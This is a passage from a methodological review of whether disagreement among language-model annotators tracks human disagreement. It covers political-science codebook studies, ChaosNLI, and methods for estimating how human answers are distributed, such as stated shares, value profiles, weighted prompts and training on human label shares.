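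The best evidence that models disagree about the same cases people disagree about comes from political science. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one yes/no task, such as judging whether a campaign message attacks the opponent, from each of 14 published studies and drew 100 random texts per task. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, and three human coders then classified every text using the same codebook, a written set of rules for applying a label. The coders worked separately and didn't discuss difficult cases.

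The measure of disagreement between models is Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer yes. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they divide evenly. A 12–1 vote scores 0.14 and an 11–2 vote scores 0.26.

| Average disagreement between models | Coders agreed | Coders split |
|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks with higher agreement among coders | 0.075 (565 texts) | 0.250 (135 texts) |
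| Seven tasks with lower agreement among coders | 0.085 (440 texts) | 0.239 (260 texts) |

Models disagreed about three times as much on texts that split the coders as on texts that did not. They disagreed about as often as the coders did on the tasks with higher agreement, but much less often on the others. In the first group, two coders disagreed on 13% of texts on average, and the scores in the table imply that two models disagreed on about 12%. In the second group, the figures were 25% for coders and about 15% for models.

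Three coders are too few to show the full distribution of human judgments, because they can only split 3–0 or 2–1. If 20% of all possible coders would dissent on a text, three chosen at random would still be unanimous 52% of the time. Many texts in the "agreed" column would probably divide a larger group, so the true contrast between the columns may be stronger than the measured one. But a 2–1 vote doesn't show whether a larger group would split 60/40 or 90/10.

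The coders were also Nakamura, Tan and Yean themselves, all PhD students trained in political science, so they repeated the comparison using other people's labels. On a task about nostalgia in party politics, disagreement between models rose from 0.163 where the original coders agreed to 0.304 where they didn't. On another task it rose from 0.276 to 0.364, an increase just short of statistical significance. Five outside specialists each labelled 20 texts from one of two tasks. They agreed with one another 93% of the time on the texts where models agreed most, and 60% of the time where models agreed least.

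165 crowd workers each labelled 20 texts from one task, half of them the texts on which models agreed most and half those on which models agreed least. Disagreement among the workers averaged 0.24 on the first half and 0.38 on the second. A score of 0.24 is equivalent to an 86/14 split, so workers disagreed a good deal even where the models hardly did. Some of this disagreement is probably due to carelessness, since the models agreed with the trained coders more than the workers did.

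### A clearer codebook

In one of the least reliable tasks, coders had to decide whether advisers in Cold War crises were discussing an adversary's domestic politics. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include, and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among the three coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most recent models also agreed more with the coders, though two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

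The coders may have agreed more partly because they had written the new rules. Disagreement also fell among the crowd workers, who had not written them, from 0.42 to 0.29. However, only 10 workers used the old codebook and 12 used the new one.

Some human disagreement is about what the instructions mean. That is a fault to correct if the evaluator wants consistent labels. But if the evaluator wants to know how people's views of a toxic comment differ, tightening the definition of "toxic" could remove the disagreement they set out to measure.

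### Bounds for the ambiguity that remains

Some texts stay ambiguous under any usable codebook, and Nakamura and colleagues propose carrying that ambiguity into later analysis. Suppose 300 of 1,000 speeches are clearly "yes", 550 are clearly "no", and 150 could reasonably be either. Counting all 150 as "no" gives a "yes" share of 30%, and counting them all as "yes" gives 45%. The researcher reports that range instead of a single figure.

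A researcher can estimate how many texts are ambiguous without reading them all by counting the texts on which models disagree, then correcting that count by checking a random sample. Suppose models disagree on 120 of 1,000 speeches, and a random sample of 100 contains three more ambiguous speeches than flagged ones. Because the sample is a tenth of the speeches, the corrected estimate is 120 + 10 × 3 = 150.

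Nakamura and colleagues applied this to 4,525 passages about climate change from United Nations speeches. They judged 24 of 200 sampled passages ambiguous and found that different defensible readings of the ambiguous passages could reverse the sign of an estimated regression coefficient.

The bounds don't require the models' vote shares to match human shares. A text that splits the models 7–6 and one that splits them 10–3 can both count as ambiguous, and the method is designed not to weight each reading by how many people hold it.

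### A weaker link on ChaosNLI

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports a less encouraging result from data with 100 human answers per item instead of three. Kohli used entropy to measure how divided the nine models and the 100 people were on each MNLI item. Like Gini impurity, entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and rises as the votes become more evenly split. The rank correlation between the models' entropy and the people's entropy was 0.30.

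A correlation of that size is only modestly useful for finding contested items. Suppose the two measures followed a joint normal distribution, and we picked the third of items on which models disagreed most. About 46% of those items would also be in the third that most divided people, compared with 33% if we picked items at random.

Unanimous votes were also less reliable than they looked. Of the 319 items on which all nine models gave the same answer, 29 (9.1%) had a different human majority. Kohli calculates that the figure would be about 0.02% if the models voted independently. Some of those human majorities may have been narrow, since 36 of the 51 items that every model got wrong were in the third of items on which people were most divided. On about half of the 51, the models mainly chose contradiction where most people had chosen something else, although contradiction was the majority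 answer on only 16.5% of all items. A shared tendency like this can make models agree on an item that divides people.

### Why the two studies differ

Much of the difference may come from the measures. Nakamura and colleagues compare averages for two groups of texts, and averages can differ clearly even when the correlation across individual texts is modest. Their crowd experiment allows a closer comparison. They fitted a line relating the workers' disagreement to the models' disagreement across 280 texts, and the slope and its margin of error imply a correlation of about 0.43, not far from Kohli's 0.30. Choosing the most and least contested texts for the experiment will have raised the 0.43 figure, while having only about 11 workers per text will have lowered it.

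The choice of items also matters, because correlations tend to be weaker when the items differ less in how contested they are. The political texts were random samples, and the three coders agreed on 72% of them, whereas ChaosNLI's MNLI part over-represents contested items.

The coders' training probably accounts for some of the gap. On the two tasks that the outside specialists labelled, crowd workers agreed with one another 60% of the time where models agreed most and 66% where models agreed least, so agreement among models didn't predict which texts would divide the crowd. It did predict this across all 14 tasks, so the link doesn't depend on trained coders.

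The evidence on task type is mixed. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five models with three human raters on the same items under different scoring criteria. On task quality, the most verifiable criterion, models agreed with people 88% as much as people agreed with each other. On two subjective criteria, the figures were 58% and 66%. A codebook might raise agreement in the same way, by giving models and people a common rule. But these figures measure agreement on scores, and don't show whether models disagree with each other on the items that divide people.

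Image classifiers show the opposite pattern. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) compared disagreement among eight classifiers with disagreement among people. The rank correlation was 0.32 for recognising objects and 0.42 for naming facial expressions, which is more subjective. They note that the expression classifiers had learned from majority votes of several people, and the object classifiers from single labels. Either the subjectivity of the task or the training labels could therefore explain the difference. Separating the two would require running one panel on both kinds of task, with many people judging each item.

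### Sending contested items to people

Even a modest signal can save human effort. In Kohli's data, at least one model dissented on 681 items, including 251 of the 280 that the panel's majority got wrong. If enough people judged those 681 items to establish the human majority answer, they would correct 90% of the panel's errors with 68% of the work of checking every item.

People can also use contested items to improve the instructions. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked with two education experts who were classifying what tutors do in online mathematics lessons. The codebook had 29 categories, plus "none". Six models from different companies applied an early version to 6,595 utterances, and the researchers picked 120 on which the models disagreed. Each expert labelled 60 of these, without seeing the models' votes, and explained every choice. GPT-5.6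 Sol then rewrote the codebook using the labels and explanations.

To compare codebooks, the researchers had the six models apply each one to 4,032 other utterances that the experts had already labelled:

| Codebook | Accuracy of the models' combined labels |
|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% |
| Rewritten by a model from the disagreements alone | 53.1% |
| Rewritten by a model, then edited by the experts (best version) | 53.7% |
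| Rewritten from the experts' answers to questions about the disagreements (best version) | 60.5% |
| Rewritten from the experts' labels and explanations | 64.9% |
| Revised by the experts themselves over six months | 57.8% |

The disagreements alone didn't help, presumably because they show where a rule is unclear but not how the experts would resolve it. Labelling and explaining took each expert about 2.8 hours, but the experts drew on six months of experience with the project, which each estimated at about 300 hours, and they had labelled the test utterances during that time. The study didn't test explanations of 120 randomly chosen utterances, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing contested ones. It covers one project with two experts, and it measures whether models give the experts' agreed answer, not whether the models' votes match how people's judgments split.

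### Where models agree and people do not

Sending only contested items to people leaves the unanimous ones unchecked. In *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), three models judged 20,000 items about compliance with international accounting standards. The researchers prioritised the 8,839 items on which the models disagreed for human annotation and reserved the 11,161 unanimous ones for training, without human review. Any errors that all three models shared would pass into the training data.

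Singh and Pakrashi measured this blind spot for image classifiers. The eight models agreed on 93% of the object images on which every person agreed, but also on 78% of the images on which people disagreed. The second figure overstates the problem, because about 50 people labelled each image and a single slip counts as disagreement. For images of facial expressions, each labelled by at most ten people, the models still agreed on 46% of those that divided people. These are small classifiers trained on hard labels, so the percentages may not carry over to language models, but Kohli's unanimous errors suggest that language models have the same blind spot.

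Adding models that share the same errors won't uncover these items. An evaluator can estimate how common they are by sending people a random sample of the unanimous items as well as the contested ones. The random check in Nakamura and colleagues' bounds already does this. Several people need to judge each item, since one person's answer can't show whether people disagree. If people would divide on 10% of the unanimous items, a random sample of 300 of them would usually give an estimate between about 7% and 13%.

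## Whether one model can supply the spread without a panel

A large panel needs dozens of model calls per item, and on ChaosNLI its vote shares were only as informative as two to four human answers. Several methods instead estimate the spread of human answers from a single model. Some need no human answers and others need thousands, so their published scores are hard to compare with a panel's.

### Asking for the shares

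The alternative that takes the least computation is to ask one model what share of people would choose each option. Models that could give the right percentages still failed to reproduce them when answering in separate calls, and asking for the percentages directly avoids the need to do so.

*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 144 short moral scenarios, which Americans rated from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). The researchers asked each model for 500 separate ratings, for the share of people who would give each rating, and for the mean and standard deviation of people's ratings. They turned the mean and standard deviation into a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale, and also averaged this curve with the shares the model had estimated. A second test used 36 questions on family and gender roles from an international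 survey covering 32 countries.

| Total variation distance from people | GPT-3.5, scenarios | GPT-4o-mini, scenarios | Qwen3-32B, scenarios | GPT-5, scenarios | GPT-4.1, survey | Llama 3.3 70B, survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 separate answers | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Stated shares | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Stated mean and standard deviation | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
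| Average of the two stated estimates | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

On the moral scenarios, the comparison changes two things at once, because the prompt for separate ratings asked for the model's own judgment while the other prompts asked what people would say. The survey comparison is cleaner because the model had to answer as one randomly selected participant, and stated shares still reduced GPT-4.1's distance from 0.52 to 0.13. The survey data came out after both models' training cutoffs, so they are unlikely to have memorised the exact figures, although earlier editions of the survey may have helped.

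Stated shares work less well with weaker models. Qwen gave usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. The stated shares from GPT-3.5 and Qwen were worse than their repeated ratings on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far votes are misplaced. Asking for the mean and standard deviation was safer with both models.

A single model can also estimate which items divide people. Across scenarios, GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation of human judgments had a correlation of 0.53 with the actual values. Disagreement among Kohli's nine models had a correlation of 0.30 with human disagreement on MNLI. The tasks and measures differ too much to rank the two methods, but an evaluator looking for contested items should try asking one model for the spread before running a panel.

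### Stated shares for one kind of person at a time

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, combined stated shares with descriptions of real survey respondents. In each prompt, they gave a respondent's age, sex, race, education, region and politics, then asked either for that person's answer or for the probability that such a person would choose each option. They averaged the results over about 100 respondents per question to get an estimate for the whole population.

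On ten questions from the US General Social Survey, the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the real answers ranged across models from 0.056 to 0.090 when the models gave single answers, and from 0.011 to 0.023 when they stated probabilities. With base-2 logarithms, on a yes/no question that splits people evenly, a divergence of 0.056 means the model's share of yes answers is off by about 27 percentage points, and 0.011 means it is off by about 12. On 16 questions about values, with data from 63 countries, stating probabilities instead of single answers reduced the divergence from 0.27–0.38 to 0.037–0.046 for three of the four models. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, gave unreadable output 85% of the time when asked for probabilities on these questions.

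Chen and colleagues also compared the models with simple statistical predictors on a different task, predicting each respondent's own answer. On the American questions, choosing the most common answer among people with similar demographics was right 58.9% of the time, and no model did better. On the international questions, this method was right about 39% of the time, and the best model was right 28% of the time.

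For the population shares, an equally simple baseline would be the answers of the real respondents used to build the table. Thousands of people answered each question, so their shares would be almost exact. A model's estimate is therefore useful only for questions that people haven't already been asked.

The models also exaggerated differences between groups. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers. An estimate can therefore match the whole population but be badly wrong about conservatives and liberals separately. On the Reddit dilemmas, demographic descriptions didn't help much either, and the persona prompts did worse than the panel.

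### Drawing a set of values for each answer

Two people of the same age and politics can judge a dilemma differently because one cares more about loyalty and the other about honesty. Dynamic Moral Profiling, the method that Russo and colleagues developed for the Reddit dilemmas, gives one model a different set of values for each answer:

1. Use a model to extract the values that commenters mention in their explanations, and group them into 60 types. Count how often each appears. Autonomy, for example, accounts for 5.5% of mentions.
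2. For each topic, draw a set of 60 frequencies from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of shares that add up to 1. The draws centre on the overall frequencies, and a parameter α controls how far they stray.
3. For each human verdict on a dilemma, draw one profile from the topic's frequencies. A profile might contain three values with weights that add up to 1.
4. Give the model one profile at a time and ask it to judge the dilemma by those values. A dilemma with 32 human verdicts gets 32 profiles and 32 answers.

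If a value's overall frequency is g, its frequency within a topic has a variance of g(1 − g)/(α + 1). Russo and colleagues set α to 10, so autonomy, which has an overall frequency of 5.5%, has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points in its frequency within a topic.

The profiles don't include any verdicts. The method can produce a split when different values favour different verdicts, and near-unanimity when most values favour the same one. This provides a mechanism for varying its answers more on items that divide people, whereas a panel's answers vary more on those items only if its members happen to disagree about them.

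The average difference from the human share fell from 22 percentage points for the panel to 8. On the most divided dilemmas it fell from 31 to 5, and on the 300 dilemmas that Russo and colleagues collected later, it fell from 24 to 11.

The 5-point gap is suspiciously low. Even if the model's probability of answering "acceptable" exactly matched the recorded human share, the share among 32 independent answers would differ from it by about 7 points by chance. Averaging the vote shares of several runs would reduce this chance error. Russo and colleagues used ten random seeds when they compared values of α, but they don't describe averaging the vote shares.

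Always guessing one half would do about as well as the method on these dilemmas, but it misses by about 25 points overall, so the method's advantage comes from the other dilemmas. The method misses by 8 points overall, about as much as an estimate from another 32 commenters would. This is surprisingly good for a method that uses only which values people tend to mention.

The choice of α may have made the result look better than it should. The error was 13.7 points with α at 5, 8.0 at 10 and 11.6 at 20, and the paper does not mention using separate dilemmas to choose among these values. It is also unclear why α matters so much. In the standard calculation, α has the same effect as adding that many observations, so 10 or 20 would make little difference to a topic with thousands of comments. If the draw did not use the comments on a topic, the "topic-specific" frequencies would differ from the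 overall ones only at random and would contain no information about the topic.

The 11-point error on new dilemmas is more credible. It is still half the panel's error, and it is lower than the roughly 16 points an evaluator would get by guessing the community's overall split every time. Variety in the prompts alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. When Russo and colleagues replaced the 60 values with the six broad categories of Moral Foundations Theory, a framework from psychology, the method did no better than existing baselines.

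### Many prompts with fitted weights

An evaluator can also treat one model under many prompts as a panel, and weight its answers so that the combined result matches people's answers. *Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025) did this for opinion surveys.

In the first stage, which uses no human answers, a model writes up to 300 profiles of imaginary respondents from attributes such as ideology and attitudes to risk. Each imaginary respondent answers the survey. The software then requests more profiles of the kinds whose answers vary most, and tries new attributes on questions where nearly all the respondents agree.

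The second stage fits the weights. If dⱼₖ is 1 when profile j chooses option k and 0 otherwise, the estimated share for option k is

Σ wⱼdⱼₖ

A regression fits the weights wⱼ to bring these estimates close to the human shares on about 85% of the survey's questions, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. The remaining questions are the test set.

Across 14 surveys from the American Trends Panel, a national panel run by the Pew Research Center, the mean squared error on the test questions was 0.014, which corresponds to a typical error of about 12 percentage points per option. With weights fitted in the same way, the mean squared error was 0.025 for profiles from a simple request for diverse people and 0.029 for profiles based on census data, so a more varied set of profiles helped.

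The weights mattered even more. On one survey, replacing them with a simple average raised the error from 0.0087 to 0.0332, or from about 9 points to 18. Most of the accuracy came from the human answers used to fit the weights, and varied prompts without those answers did much worse.

Wang and colleagues also tried profiles written for Americans on a survey from Hong Kong, with new weights fitted to Hong Kong's answers. These profiles had a lower average error than ones written for Hong Kong, but the local profiles more often did better on the questions where the two populations differed most. Weights only change how much each profile's answer counts, so if no profile gives an answer that is common in Hong Kong, no choice of weights can produce it, just as no weighting can change the result of a unanimous panel.

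The method also needs human answers to most of a survey before it can estimate the rest. It suits a researcher who wants to know how people would have answered a question missing from an old survey, but not an evaluator who has new items and no human answers.

### Training on human shares

The most direct method is to train a model to output the human distribution. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, trained two open models on datasets in which several people had labelled most items. They read the probability each model gave to every label, so they didn't need repeated answers.

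The training mainly minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the human shares and the model's probabilities. A smaller term rewards the majority answer, which makes training more stable. Five annotators give only a rough estimate of the human distribution, so at each step the software also shifts the human shares slightly in the direction that most worsens the model's fit. This makes the model less likely to fit noise in the sample.

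| Qwen2.5-7B | MNLI, KL divergence | MNLI, accuracy | SNLI, KL divergence | SNLI, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without this training | 1.77 | 83.5% | 2.08 | 83.1% |
| Trained on majority answers | 0.74 | 89.2% | 0.72 | 92.6% |
| Trained on human shares | 0.23 | 89.0% | 0.31 | 93.0% |

The two kinds of training produced almost the same accuracy, but training on human shares reduced the divergence by more than half.

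The remaining divergence is partly due to chance. On an item that splits evenly between two options, even the exact population shares would diverge from five people's answers by about 0.12 on average, and on an even three-way split by about 0.25. Most items in these datasets are less divided, so some of the 0.23 is probably real error. The untrained model's 1.77 also looks worse than it would on other measures, because Kullback-Leibler divergence heavily penalises near-zero shares.

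Training needs far more human data than the other methods. The MNLI sample contained 10,000 items with five labels each, and Chen and colleagues trained on 80% of them, or about 40,000 labels. They note that most existing datasets have only one label per item. On pairs of chatbot replies, some of which had a single annotator, training on shares reduced the divergence only from 0.83 to 0.68.

They also tested each model on items from the datasets used to train it, so the results don't show how well it would do on a new task. Wang and colleagues report that a model trained on survey answers from 46 countries did transfer to new topics. It scored 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.71 to 0.75 for their weighted profiles, which used less than 3% as much data.

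### Comparing methods that use different human data

A plain panel uses no human answers, while most of its strongest rivals do:

| Method | Human data it needs | Where it has trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Panel with equal weights | None | Errors that the models share |
| Stated shares | None | Weaker models, long answer scales |
| Dynamic Moral Profiling | Explanations from thousands of comments in the same community | Needs people's reasons as well as their answers |
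| Weighted prompts | Human shares for about 85% of a survey's questions | New surveys, answers that no profile gives |
| Training on human shares | Several labels on each of thousands of items | Tasks with one label per item |

The Reddit comparison between the panel and Dynamic Moral Profiling is therefore uneven, because the profiles came from explanations written by the same commenters whose verdicts served as the target. The profiles don't reveal the verdict on any one dilemma, but an evaluator with those comments could also calculate each topic's average split or use some of the verdicts to correct the panel.

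For example, the evaluator could move every panel share a third of the way towards 50%. A panel that votes 80/20 where people split evenly would then be off by 20 points instead of 30. But where people split 95/5 and the panel is unanimous, its error would grow from 5 points to about 12. Testing the adjustment on a few hundred dilemmas with human verdicts would show whether it is worthwhile.

In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) show how much such a correction can change a comparison. They asked models survey questions in several ways, then fitted a regression that converts a model's share for an option into a predicted human share. For five leading models, stated shares averaged 80.1 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match, and distributions made from five repeated answers averaged 64.0. The correction raised these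 averages to 85.1 and 84.6, narrowing the gap from 16.1 points to 0.5. One to ten human distributions were often enough to fit the regression.

But the correction may succeed by discarding the model's answer. On one of the three surveys, with prompts that gave no demographic details, nine of the fifteen corrected scores were exactly 80.3, and those nine came from four models and all three ways of asking. The most likely explanation is that the regression predicted the same share for every option regardless of the model's answer, which amounts to guessing an even split. Any comparison that lets methods use human data should include the even split as a baseline, along with the average human split on similar items.

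A fair test would give the panel and the alternatives the same human answers and score them on the same new items. The Reddit study comes closest because it scores both methods on the same dilemmas, but only one of the methods used human data. Stated shares are the fairest comparison for a plain panel because neither needs human data, but none of these studies compares the two directly on the same items.

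### Pooling the distributions that models state

An evaluator could also ask several models to state the shares and then average their answers. None of the studies here tests whether such an average is closer to the human shares than the best single model's estimate. The closest test using different models is the forecasting study by Aitchison and colleagues, which averaged stated probabilities but scored them against world events.

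By squared error, the average still can't be worse than its typical member, but stated shares leave less for pooling to correct, because each model can express a split by itself. Suppose 60% of people say yes:

| | Four hard labels (yes, yes, yes, no) | Four stated "yes" shares (70%, 75%, 75%, 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled "yes" share | 75% | 75% |
| Average member's squared error | 0.2100 | 0.0238 |
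| Diversity | 0.1875 | 0.0013 |
| Pooled squared error | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |

Both pools give the same estimate, but pooling removes 89% of the average member's error in the first case and only 5% in the second, where asking one model would have done almost as well. Pooling would have helped more if the four stated shares had fallen on both sides of 60%.

Different models may make similar errors when they state a distribution. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, asked six models to imagine a group of computer security professionals and write how each member would answer a survey. The models' answers varied less than the professionals' and tended towards the middle of the scale. If different models share these tendencies, averaging their estimates will preserve them. The evidence is limited, though, because one part of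 the study had only six human respondents, and models may do worse when they invent individual experts than when they state percentages.

Dillion and colleagues averaged two estimates that the same model had stated in different forms, which provides a related test within single models. In all six columns of the earlier table, the combined estimate was closer to people's judgments than the two separate estimates were on average. It was closer than the better of the two only for GPT-4o-mini, and tied with the better one for GPT-5.

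Pooling different models could face the same problem when one is much better than the others. On the family survey, GPT-4.1's stated shares differed from people's by 0.13 and Llama's by 0.24. An equal average of the two could be off by as much as about 0.185, which would be worse than using GPT-4.1 alone. The average would beat 0.13 only if the models erred in opposite directions on many of the same questions, and an evaluator would need some human answers to check this.
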